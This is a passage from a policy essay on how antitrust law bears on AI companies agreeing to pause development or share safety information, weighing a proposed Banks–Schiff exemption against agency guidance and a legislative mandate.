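The experts' preference for guidance is harder to apply to a pause, because guidance can only explain existing law, which probably forbids a bare agreement to slow down. One expert pointed out that the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably stops agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety. Accurate guidance would therefore have to warn companies against most agreed pauses. Some of the experts may consider that the right result, and one wanted regulation in advance instead of any agreement among companies.

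The most direct evidence so far that antitrust law has deterred AI companies from working together came in June, when Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had "not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns. However, Meserole represents those companies, and distillation costs them money. His testimony is weak evidence of whether they would slow down if they could.

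An exemption for sharing information would be useful even if the companies' legal fears are mostly an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the bill, argues that companies would then "lose the excuse for staying silent" about dangerous flaws.

The same argument is weaker for a slowdown, because companies could profit far more from misusing permission to restrict output than from misusing permission to report jailbreaks. The deeper disagreement is about who should decide when safety justifies reducing competition. Under the Banks–Schiff bill, the companies would decide and would defend their choice in court if challenged. Most of the Chamber's experts would leave the decision to agencies and judges applying existing law, though one doubted that today's agencies were capable of this. Under a mandate, elected legislators would decide.

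A mandate is the better way to impose a long slowdown, since it binds every developer in the country and the public can see the rules. But a dangerous capability could appear well before Congress passes one, and a short, public exemption would then be much better than nothing. The companies' reaction to limits on the exemption, such as a deadline and an outside judge, would also help show whether they want to pause for safety or to be protected from competition, since a company concerned with safety has little reason to object to them.
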